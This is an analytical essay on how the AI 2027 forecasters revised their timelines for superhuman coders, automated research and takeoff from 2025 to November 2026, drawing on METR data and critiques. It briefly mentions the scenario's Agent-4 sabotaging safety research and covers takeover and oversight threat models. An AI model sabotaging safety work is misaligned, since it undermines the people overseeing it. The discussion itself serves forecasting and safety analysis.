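| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| A range for the share of progress that comes from software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| That share starts at 55% instead of 50% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
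| New schedule for growth in research staff | no change | 4 months later |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | no change | 2 months later |
| A range for how much each superexponential doubling shortens | 1 month later | 1 month later |

Lifland measured each effect with 5,000 simulations, with an error of a month or two, so the rows don't add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months.

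The change in the second row has opposite effects on the two methods because they start from different time horizons. In April, Lifland's simulations had a 45% chance of superexponential growth from the start. In the revised time-horizon method, the chance is 25% at the start and rises later. This delays a forecast that starts from a 15-minute horizon, but slightly brings forward one that starts with an AI already able to do tasks of several hours.

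Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030, already later than one of the corrected medians and close to the other. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He cited the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift").

### December 2025: one model for timelines and takeoff

The AI Futures Model, which the team released at the end of December, simulates the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. The 2025 supplements had modeled the SC and the takeoff separately, with different assumptions about computing power and diminishing returns.

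The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). With 5% of the company's computing power, an AC would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders working without AI. This is much easier to reach than the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, so the AC comes first and its dates aren't comparable with the scenario's March 2027 date for the SC.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend, adjusting for changes in staff, chips and help from AI, until it reaches the horizon the forecaster thinks an automated coder (AC) needs. In the second, AI acquires research taste until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers, and progress eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence.

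The same equations apply in all three stages. In simplified form, they make a loop:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = rate of experiments × value of each experiment

Software efficiency measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old one. Effective compute determines how well the AI codes and how good its research taste is. Better coding raises the rate of experiments, though the supply of chips limits that rate. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Accumulated research makes software more efficient, but each further gain takes more research than the last.

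Whether this loop speeds up depends on the two parameters Lifland called M and beta. If the next tenfold gain in software efficiency takes four times as much research as the last one, but the last one made AI's research taste five times as valuable, the next gain takes four-fifths as long. If taste became only three times as valuable, it takes a third longer. (These numbers are illustrative and hold chips and coding fixed.)

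### Where the extra years came from

With Lifland's inputs at their central values, the April 2025 time-horizon model gave an SC in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031, between 3.25 and 5 years later. The authors broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the SC arrives | about 2 years |
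| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting chips for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year |

The first row includes diminishing returns and the interpolation bug, both of which the authors had already corrected in the old model. For anyone who had followed those revisions, the widely quoted "three to five years" therefore counts some corrections twice. The new model's date for the SC is only about two to three years later than the fully corrected median of November 2029.

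Some reports explained the delay differently. The Japanese commentary *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), for example, attributed it to shortages of power, data centres and chips. Computing power did contribute, but the largest factor was how useful AI is to researchers before it can replace them.

The new takeoff forecast was also slower. If better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In the 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling would take about 30% less time than the last under the same condition. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% of the simulations they shortened at least as quickly as in the old forecast's median.

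Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because the company keeps getting more chips even if the feedback loop is weak. This is partly why the new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027 also tended to have stronger feedback loops, which supports Lifland's view that an early superhuman coder and a fast takeoff tend to occur together.

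### What the authors themselves believed

The model's output is different from its authors' own forecasts. Lifland had three dates for the AC at the end of 2025:

- The median of his simulations was late 2030.
- The model's date with every input at its median was May 2031. (一色 reported this date, which appears to be the website's default at the time.)
- His all-things-considered median was mid-2032.

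He added time for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had. But he put the later milestone of AGI 1.5 years earlier than the model's forecast, AI Futures Project explained in January 2026, because the model left out AI's ability to speed up chip production and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo also added a year to the model's dates for the AC and the SAR, giving him medians of 2030 and 2031. The model clashed with his intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He still expected events to unfold roughly as AI 2027 describes, but to take a year or two longer, with the leading company less far ahead of its rivals.

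Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. In AI Futures Project's record of these forecasts, AGI means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Most of the shift in the forecasts happened before the new model came out. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to the end of 2029 by August and to 2030 by November. Lifland moved his to 2035 in November after seeing intermediate results. The authors said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

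The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* wrongly presented Kokotajlo's remark that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario as his explanation of the December revision. According to AI Futures Project's record, he made the remark in November, before the revision was released. Slow real-world progress was not the main reason for the model's later dates.

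### April 2026: faster progress in coding

Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These starting dates are slightly earlier than the ones they gave in December. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier.

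The authors gave four reasons:

- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements, which shows a faster trend.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend of 2024 onward.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

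In a simple extrapolation, the shorter doubling time has a larger effect than the lower required horizon. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Measurements support the shorter doubling time, but the lower required horizon is another judgment about a number that nobody has measured.

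The update also cited evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The authors also gave a little weight to the fact that some company researchers they respect were still predicting automated research within a few years. They said that if those researchers had all thought an AC impossible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so their confidence should count as some evidence for it.

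### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dated 16 August, kept the time-horizon method and added two methods that don't require guessing what horizon an AC needs.

The authors gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an AC arrives and d is the doubling time, the wait is:

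time = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the AC. Then (20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) is 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the AC arrives around May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much the date depends on each:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|
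| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

All the values in the table come from evidence the authors discussed. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 in an internal survey. The full model gives 32 for the AC in the median case, but the authors expected the true figure to be a little lower.

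The doubling time also relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend.

Even the adjusted figure is uncertain, because part of the increase may come from a change of method. The first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers thought uplift was growing more slowly.

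The other new method uses revenue. In the data so far, a leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The forecasters guess what revenue a company would have when it gets an AC, then extend the relationship to that revenue. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

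All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and the methods share one model of computing power and research. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

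Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. Very fast takeoffs became less likely because the model now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms. A forthcoming test of research taste had the opposite effect because it led Lifland to raise his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how much better the best researchers are than the median.

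Brendan Halstead, who published his first set of forecasts in this update, trusted the model less. He lowered his model results from 70% to 60% for an AC by January 2030, and from almost 90% to 80% for one by January 2035. He also gave a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck would make even the fastest takeoffs from AC to TED-AI last at least six months.

The update clarified that all its dates assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, without a government slowdown. The authors had not applied this assumption consistently before, so small differences between their older and newer personal forecasts may not be real changes of mind.

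### November 2026: back to 2027

The next revision was much larger. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its AI. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluding that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

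This surprised even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them. In August he had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now all the authors expected a SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
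|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain a takeoff | some time in 2027 |
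| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date is the earliest because the selected simulations usually start with AI whose research taste already roughly matches a median researcher's, and because they include further speed-ups from automation. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 gives a later date, since it implies slower growth.

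Selecting runs this way assumes that the model is correct and the surprise was an unlikely outcome. But the model gave less than a 4% chance to what METR reported, so it may be wrong, in which case the runs that match November's speed-up are a poor basis for forecasting 2027. The authors looked for a mistake in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, though most of them rely on data about one company, much of it from the company itself.

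The main evidence is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR bases its estimate of the pace on scores from well-specified tests, which may exaggerate progress on messier work.

The evidence for lasting acceleration also depends on models that outsiders can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz pointed out that results from public models alone are compatible with a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. He argued that a single jump no longer explains the results once the unreleased models are included. He found the report unsurprising because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. His later post,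 *Quickly, There's No Time*, nevertheless put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Naam objected more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's real-world time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend. These data don't directly contradict METR's finding, because they concern other companies and a different measure, but they are a reason to doubt that faster progress on tests will lead to a SAR on the same schedule.

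Lifland and colleagues also calculated that the 1.7x speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, but that result depends on how they compared the two. A simpler conversion would put AI roughly on schedule. If algorithms account for half of progress, as AI 2027 assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7x corresponds to an algorithmic progress multiplier of 2.4. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

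### The medians by date

The table separates the superhuman coder (SC) milestone from the easier automated coder (AC) milestone, and model outputs from personal forecasts. The April 2026 medians for AGI are the January medians minus the reported shift of about 1.5 years.

| Date | Forecast | Superhuman coder | Automated Coder | AGI or SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's time-horizon model | August 2027 | | |
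| April 2025 | Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model | December 2028 | | |
| April 2025 | Lifland, personal | 2030 | | AGI: 2031 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, personal | | | AGI: 2028 |
| May 2025 | Lifland's time-horizon model | February 2029 | | |
| May 2025 | Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model | March 2030 | | |
| December 2025 | Lifland's time-horizon model, all corrections | November 2029 | | |
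| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | December 2031 (inputs at medians) | late 2030 | |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Lifland, personal | | early to mid-2032 | AGI: January 2035 |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Kokotajlo, personal | | late 2029 or 2030 | AGI: December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Lifland, personal | | mid-2030 | AGI: about mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, personal | | mid-2028 | AGI: about mid-2029 |
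| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, personal | | slightly earlier than in April | SAR: end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | | | SAR: 2027 |

### The scenario's text and AI 2040

None of these revisions changed the story's dates. Apart from the corrected graph in the March 2027 chapter, AI 2027 presents its authors' later views in added notes. The timelines supplement likewise keeps most of its April 2025 numbers next to dated corrections, so readers can still check the original forecast.

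The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out between the April and August 2026 updates. It describes a deliberate slowdown that holds AI at about the level of top human experts. Research for the scenario led the team to add training runs to the AI Futures Model, so they can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay each milestone. *AI 2040* also has its own takeoff forecast.

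This connection is closer than in AI 2027, where the takeoff supplement assumed a fixed stock of chips while the company in the story kept adding more. The year in AI 2040's title also has a different meaning, because its dates depend on governments and companies agreeing to slow down, while the group's quarterly forecasts assume that they don't.

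## How much of the scenario depends on the timelines model

The authors moved their forecasts by years without changing the scenario's dates. A reader who rejects the timelines model altogether could no longer treat March 2027 as a well-supported date for the superhuman coder (SC), but much of the rest of the scenario doesn't depend on that model.

### What each claim rests on

| Claim in the scenario or its supplements | Main support | Effect of rejecting the timelines model |
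|---|---|---|
| SC in March 2027 | Timelines forecast | Loses its main published support |
| Superintelligence nine months after the SC | Takeoff forecast | The length can stand, but the dates need a new starting point |
| 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | Compute forecast | Almost none |
| 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed | Compute forecast, if an SC exists | The chips exist, but there is no SC to run on them |
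| Agent-4 sabotages safety research | Arguments about how training shapes goals | The arguments stand, but the company may have longer to find the problem |
| A small committee decides, and laws come too late | The speed of the takeoff | Stands if the takeoff still lasts about a year |

Kokotajlo chose 2027 before the timelines model existed, so an error in the model doesn't refute his reasons for choosing that year. But those reasons were mostly intuitive, and the model was the part of the case for 2027 that other people could inspect.

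The takeoff forecast starts in March 2027, but its main inputs are surveys and guesses about how research works, none of which refers to a particular year. The timelines forecast, however, takes its final progress multipliers from the takeoff forecast. Doubts about METR's time-horizon trend therefore affect only the date of the superhuman coder, while doubts about how much AI speeds up research also affect everything after it.

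No numerical model covers the scenario's politics or misalignment, but several lessons that Alexander draws from the story in Astral Codex Ten depend on events moving quickly. He argues that a takeoff this fast leaves no time for a popular campaign or safety legislation, so the outcome depends on a company's leaders, alignment team and other employees. He also expects open models, which anyone can download, to stay a year or two behind the leading companies. If the takeoff lasts only a year or two, open models will be little better than those of 2025 when the leading companies' models pass human level, and too weak to act as a check on superintelligence. And if America is about to reach superintelligence three months before China, China has a reason to do something drastic first.

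All of these arguments compare the length of the takeoff with something else, such as the time it takes to pass a law or a company's lead over its rivals. They would hold as well for a takeoff in 2035 as for one in 2027, but they would fail if the takeoff lasted ten years.

Other lessons don't depend on an early date or a fast takeoff. Alexander expected governments to become alarmed about AI hacking before AI bioweapons, because AI was improving quickly at coding, hacking needs no laboratory, and the world has more hackers than would-be bioterrorists. He also thought much would depend on whether companies let their AIs reason in a form that people can't read.

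### If the superhuman coder arrives in 2030

When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC) was 2030, so moving the story to March 2030 is a fair test of how much of it depends on the date.

The largest numerical change is in the supply of chips. Dean forecast 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026 and 100 million for the end of 2027. By the end of 2029, the stock would reach 225 million if it then grew by only 1.5x a year, or about 500 million at his earlier rate of 2.25x. A company with a fifth of the stock would have 45 to 100 million, compared with the 7 million he forecast for early 2027. If it used 6% of them to run AI researchers, as OpenBrain does, it could run 1.3 to 2.9 million copies of a model like Agent-3 instead of 200,000. Some of this advantage would disappear if the SC came late because it had to be a much larger model.

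More chips at the start wouldn't necessarily mean a faster takeoff. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the chips available for experiments increase about fivefold during the year. Moving chips from other uses accounts for a factor of 2.5, and OpenBrain could do that in any year. The remaining factor of about two comes from new chips and would probably be smaller in 2030, because Dean expected production to grow more slowly by then. Lifland's view that a late SC implies a slower takeoff is consistent with this.

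Nobody can say who would be in the race. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. The authors later judged that the leading American companies were within two months of one another, and in August 2026 they put China about seven months behind. Three more years could widen or close these gaps. A rival is dangerous in the story because the lead is short and the takeoff is fast. A two-month lead is a large part of a nine-month takeoff, but it would hardly matter in one that lasted five years.

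Governments would have almost five years from the scenario's publication to prepare, instead of two. The American president in March 2030 will be whoever wins the 2028 election, so the scenario's White House scenes would involve different people. Alexander's point about company insiders would still hold once the takeoff began, but legislators could act before then. He suggests, for example, that companies could commit, or be forced, to publish their safety cases (their arguments that a system is safe), which would be far easier to arrange in five years than in two. Hundreds of people could then check the companies' plans, instead of tens.

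The parts of the plot that don't need an SC would still hold after the move, and some have already happened in a recognisable form. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the story's Agent-1, which becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to it. In the story, OpenBrain likewise keeps Agent-2 to itself.

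FutureSearch also draws a looser parallel. In the story's May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge later blocked the designation. A dispute between a government and a company is quite different from a company sidelining its own employees, and a reader who accepts matches this loose will find many. FutureSearch was more impressed than it had expected to be, but moved its SC forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

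### Grading the predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compares the pace of real events with the pace in its own scenario. A pace of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, after two or three months, but OpenAI took until October, or about six months, which is a pace of around 0.4.

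The overall result in February 2026 was about 65%, averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave 75%, but seven of those concerned computing power, which the authors considered less informative about AI's abilities. They later raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August 2026 they gave a range of 70–90%.

Part of that rise may come from a change in what they counted. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of their clearest misses. They had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, up from 72%, and the best result was 74.5%. But they also dropped the computing power predictions for late 2025, a category that had been mostly on pace, so the net effect is unclear.

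To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the time between the scenario's publication and the event:

date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) ÷ pace

Here 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. For full automation of coding they use the start of 2027, slightly before the story's SC. The dates for other paces follow from the same formula:

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
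|---|---|---|
| 60% | early 2028 | late 2029 |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

The formula stretches the whole scenario evenly, although in 2027 the scenario starts to rely on AI speeding up its own development instead of on existing trends. The February estimate allowed for some of this. At a pace of 65%, takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, but an expected slowdown in the growth of chips and staff moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

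The scenario's financial predictions have been the closest to what happened. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and that valuations had caught up with it. These figures are good evidence that customers find AI useful, but they don't measure whether AI can do research.

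The growth of AI's contribution to software research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, had the worst result. The authors scored it at only 17% of the predicted pace. They explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had corrected their estimate of the starting point. As a hypothetical example, if they had expected AI's speed-up to rise from 1.10 to 1.20 during 2025 but later concluded that it had risen from 1.00 to 1.12, the gain measured from the original 1.10 would be 0.02 instead of 0.10. That would score as 20% of the predicted pace, even though the true increase of 0.12 was larger than predicted.

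The AI 2027 authors' explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the problem. At the end of 2025, AI was helping researchers about as much as the authors had thought it was at the beginning of the year. They had overestimated the help partly because METR's trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, came out after the scenario.

The qualitative predictions for 2025 mostly held up. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents spread faster than agents for personal errands. Some of these predictions were easy, as the authors admit, because they described things that were already true. The AI Futures Project was less satisfied with the predictions for mid-2026. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together under state control at that point, but the project saw no sign of this by August 2026. It also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic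 were not yet secure against threats that the scenario's OpenBrain can withstand by then. It thought its biggest quantitative error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

### Time horizons and the missing threshold

METR's time horizons allow a more direct test of the timelines model. The longest 80% time horizon METR had measured by May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. A horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 that doubled every 4.5 months, the model's initial doubling time, would double 3.1 times in 14 months and reach about 2 hours 10 minutes. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would reach about 2 hours 55 minutes.

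Those figures leave out the model's speed-ups from AI. Adding them, with Lifland's central inputs, gives the following:

| Growth | No speed-ups | Corrected formula | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 h 10 min | about 2 h 30 min | about 3 h 15 min |
| Superexponential | 2 h 55 min | about 4 h 15 min | about 10 h |

The measurement falls near the middle of the table. The model's forecast was good, and more accurate than METR's long-run trend, which would have given only one hour. But METR changed its set of tasks between the two dates, so the horizons of 15 minutes and 3 hours 6 minutes aren't strictly comparable. The result also doesn't settle the dispute over superexponential growth. If the corrected speed-ups are right, the measured horizon is between the exponential and superexponential paths, and a small change in the tasks could move it closer to either.

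The authors reached a similar result in February 2026, after adjusting for the new tasks. Time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve in the scenario's original graph.

Much of the test was still to come, because the same run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from 3 hours 6 minutes would take more than five doublings in about seven months, or about one every six weeks. Between March 2025 and May 2026, each doubling took nearly four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives a doubling time of about four months and projects that tasks that take people weeks will come within reach in 2027.

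Even a perfect match up to May 2026 would be weak evidence of when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives, because the model's forecast for that month doesn't depend on the time horizon an SC needs. Lifland assumed an SC needs a horizon of 10 work-years, while Jurkovic assumed 1.5 work-months. The record so far fits both assumptions equally well, but if horizons keep doubling as they did over the 14 months to May 2026, they reach Jurkovic's threshold around May 2028 and Lifland's in mid-2030. The AI Futures Project now acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

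Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar problem with forecasts of benchmark scores. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress, but someone can also expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. This is an important difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Two people who disagree about this could make the same correct predictions for 2026 and still disagree by decades about when automation will happen.

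An older forecast shows how one wrong input can spoil the result. Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing it with the human brain. A reader quoted Alexander's retrospective on her work in the LessWrong comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. According to the retrospective, her forecasts of spending and the price of computing power were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. This made her dates too late, whereas an error in the SC's threshold could move the date in either direction.

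A reader on Second Thoughts made the same point about the plot, which he divided into two stories. In the first, AI makes ordinary progress until early 2027. In the second, it makes a huge leap from scoring well on benchmarks to doing most office work. He thinks the first could come true without the second, because jobs are full of awkward tasks that AI shows little sign of handling. Lifland thinks evidence about the second story will appear before the leap, though people will have to interpret it carefully.

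### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from inside the AI companies, but little of it was public six months after the scenario came out, so FutureSearch looked at what the companies seemed to be trying to do. In its *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Schwarz judged that only Anthropic was concentrating on using AI to speed up its own research. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, and xAI and Meta were busy with chatbots and companions. He took this as weak evidence that a takeoff would come much later than in the scenario, and added that Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety.

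A year later, that evidence looks weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, but METR was finding at the time that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the AI 2027 team to move its forecast back to 2027. METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead.

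The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference matters for the forecasts because an overall pace of 1.4 would lower the estimated speed-up due to AI from 1.7x to about 1.3x.

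Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. Those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. They may be overestimating, but the takeoff forecast would also predict a large gap between personal productivity and the company's progress, since researchers still have to wait for experiments. People also still direct the work. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

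None of the methods in the authors' November 2026 forecast uses the thresholds or gaps of the April 2025 timelines model, so someone who accepts all of titotal's criticisms can still think that AI will take over AI research in 2027. The case for that date now depends on the assumption that a short period of rapid progress at one company will continue. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the most important new data, whereas anyone could download the April 2025 model and look for mistakes.

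### Acting on a flawed model

titotal objected to more than the model's errors. He thought people shouldn't make important decisions on the basis of a model unless it has a strong conceptual justification or has been validated against data, and he had seen people base "life decisions" on AI 2027. He advised them to look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid any that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong.

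By that standard, the model's record is now mixed. Its forecast of the trend has passed a test against new data, but no measurement so far could test its threshold for the superhuman coder.

Lifland defended the timelines model as the "least bad" one available. He knew it was imperfect, but it influenced his own views more than any other model did. Publishing it also let other people check his reasoning, and titotal could find the interpolation bug because the code was public. On AXRP, Lifland made a similar case for the scenario as a whole. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working out specific possibilities in detail is valuable even when each one is unlikely.

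In the discussion of titotal's critique, one commenter asked what better model people should use, since a person who ignores every model still relies on some guess about the future. Another replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, because its numbers make it seem more reliable than it is. He mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a paper on government debt that people used to justify austerity before others found an error in its spreadsheet. A third suggested combining many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's very little weight.

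The reply that had praised titotal's technical work argued that he was worrying about the wrong people. Far more people ignore AI than overreact to it, and carrying on as usual is also a bet. Most people who had changed their plans were doing things like saving less for a few years or moving into AI safety work, which wouldn't ruin them if they were wrong. According to the reply, probably no plan in AI policy suits every timeline. Someone who expects AGI in three years should perhaps seek influence with the current government, while someone who expects it in thirty should build up expertise first. A compromise could be poor preparation for both. The reply also acknowledged that false alarms may be especially damaging in policy, because they use up credibility.

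Much of this disagreement is about what precautions cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and brings a benefit B only if the SC arrives by the end of 2027. It is worth taking if the probability of that is greater than C ÷ B. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the probability must be more than 10%. If the benefit is only twice the cost, it must be more than 50%. The corrections to the time-horizon model lowered Lifland's probability from about 55% to about 30%, so they would leave the first decision unchanged and reverse the second. titotal's warning therefore applies most strongly to people making costly, irreversible choices, and the case for using a flawed model is strongest when acting on it costs little.

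Another common objection is that the scenario requires too many steps to all happen as described. This is decisive against the plot as a prediction, but most reasons for preparing depend on far fewer steps. They don't require a theft in February or a leak in October, and most don't require the SC to arrive in March 2027. On the illustrative curve with a median of December 2028, the chance of an SC is 18% by March 2027 and 74% by the end of 2030. The objection is stronger against the claims that a fast takeoff will follow and that its AIs will be misaligned, because the scenario's main warning depends on both, whatever the year.

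Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but his advice is close to titotal's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he rejects any plan that assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, and any plan that would fail with no fallback if they do.
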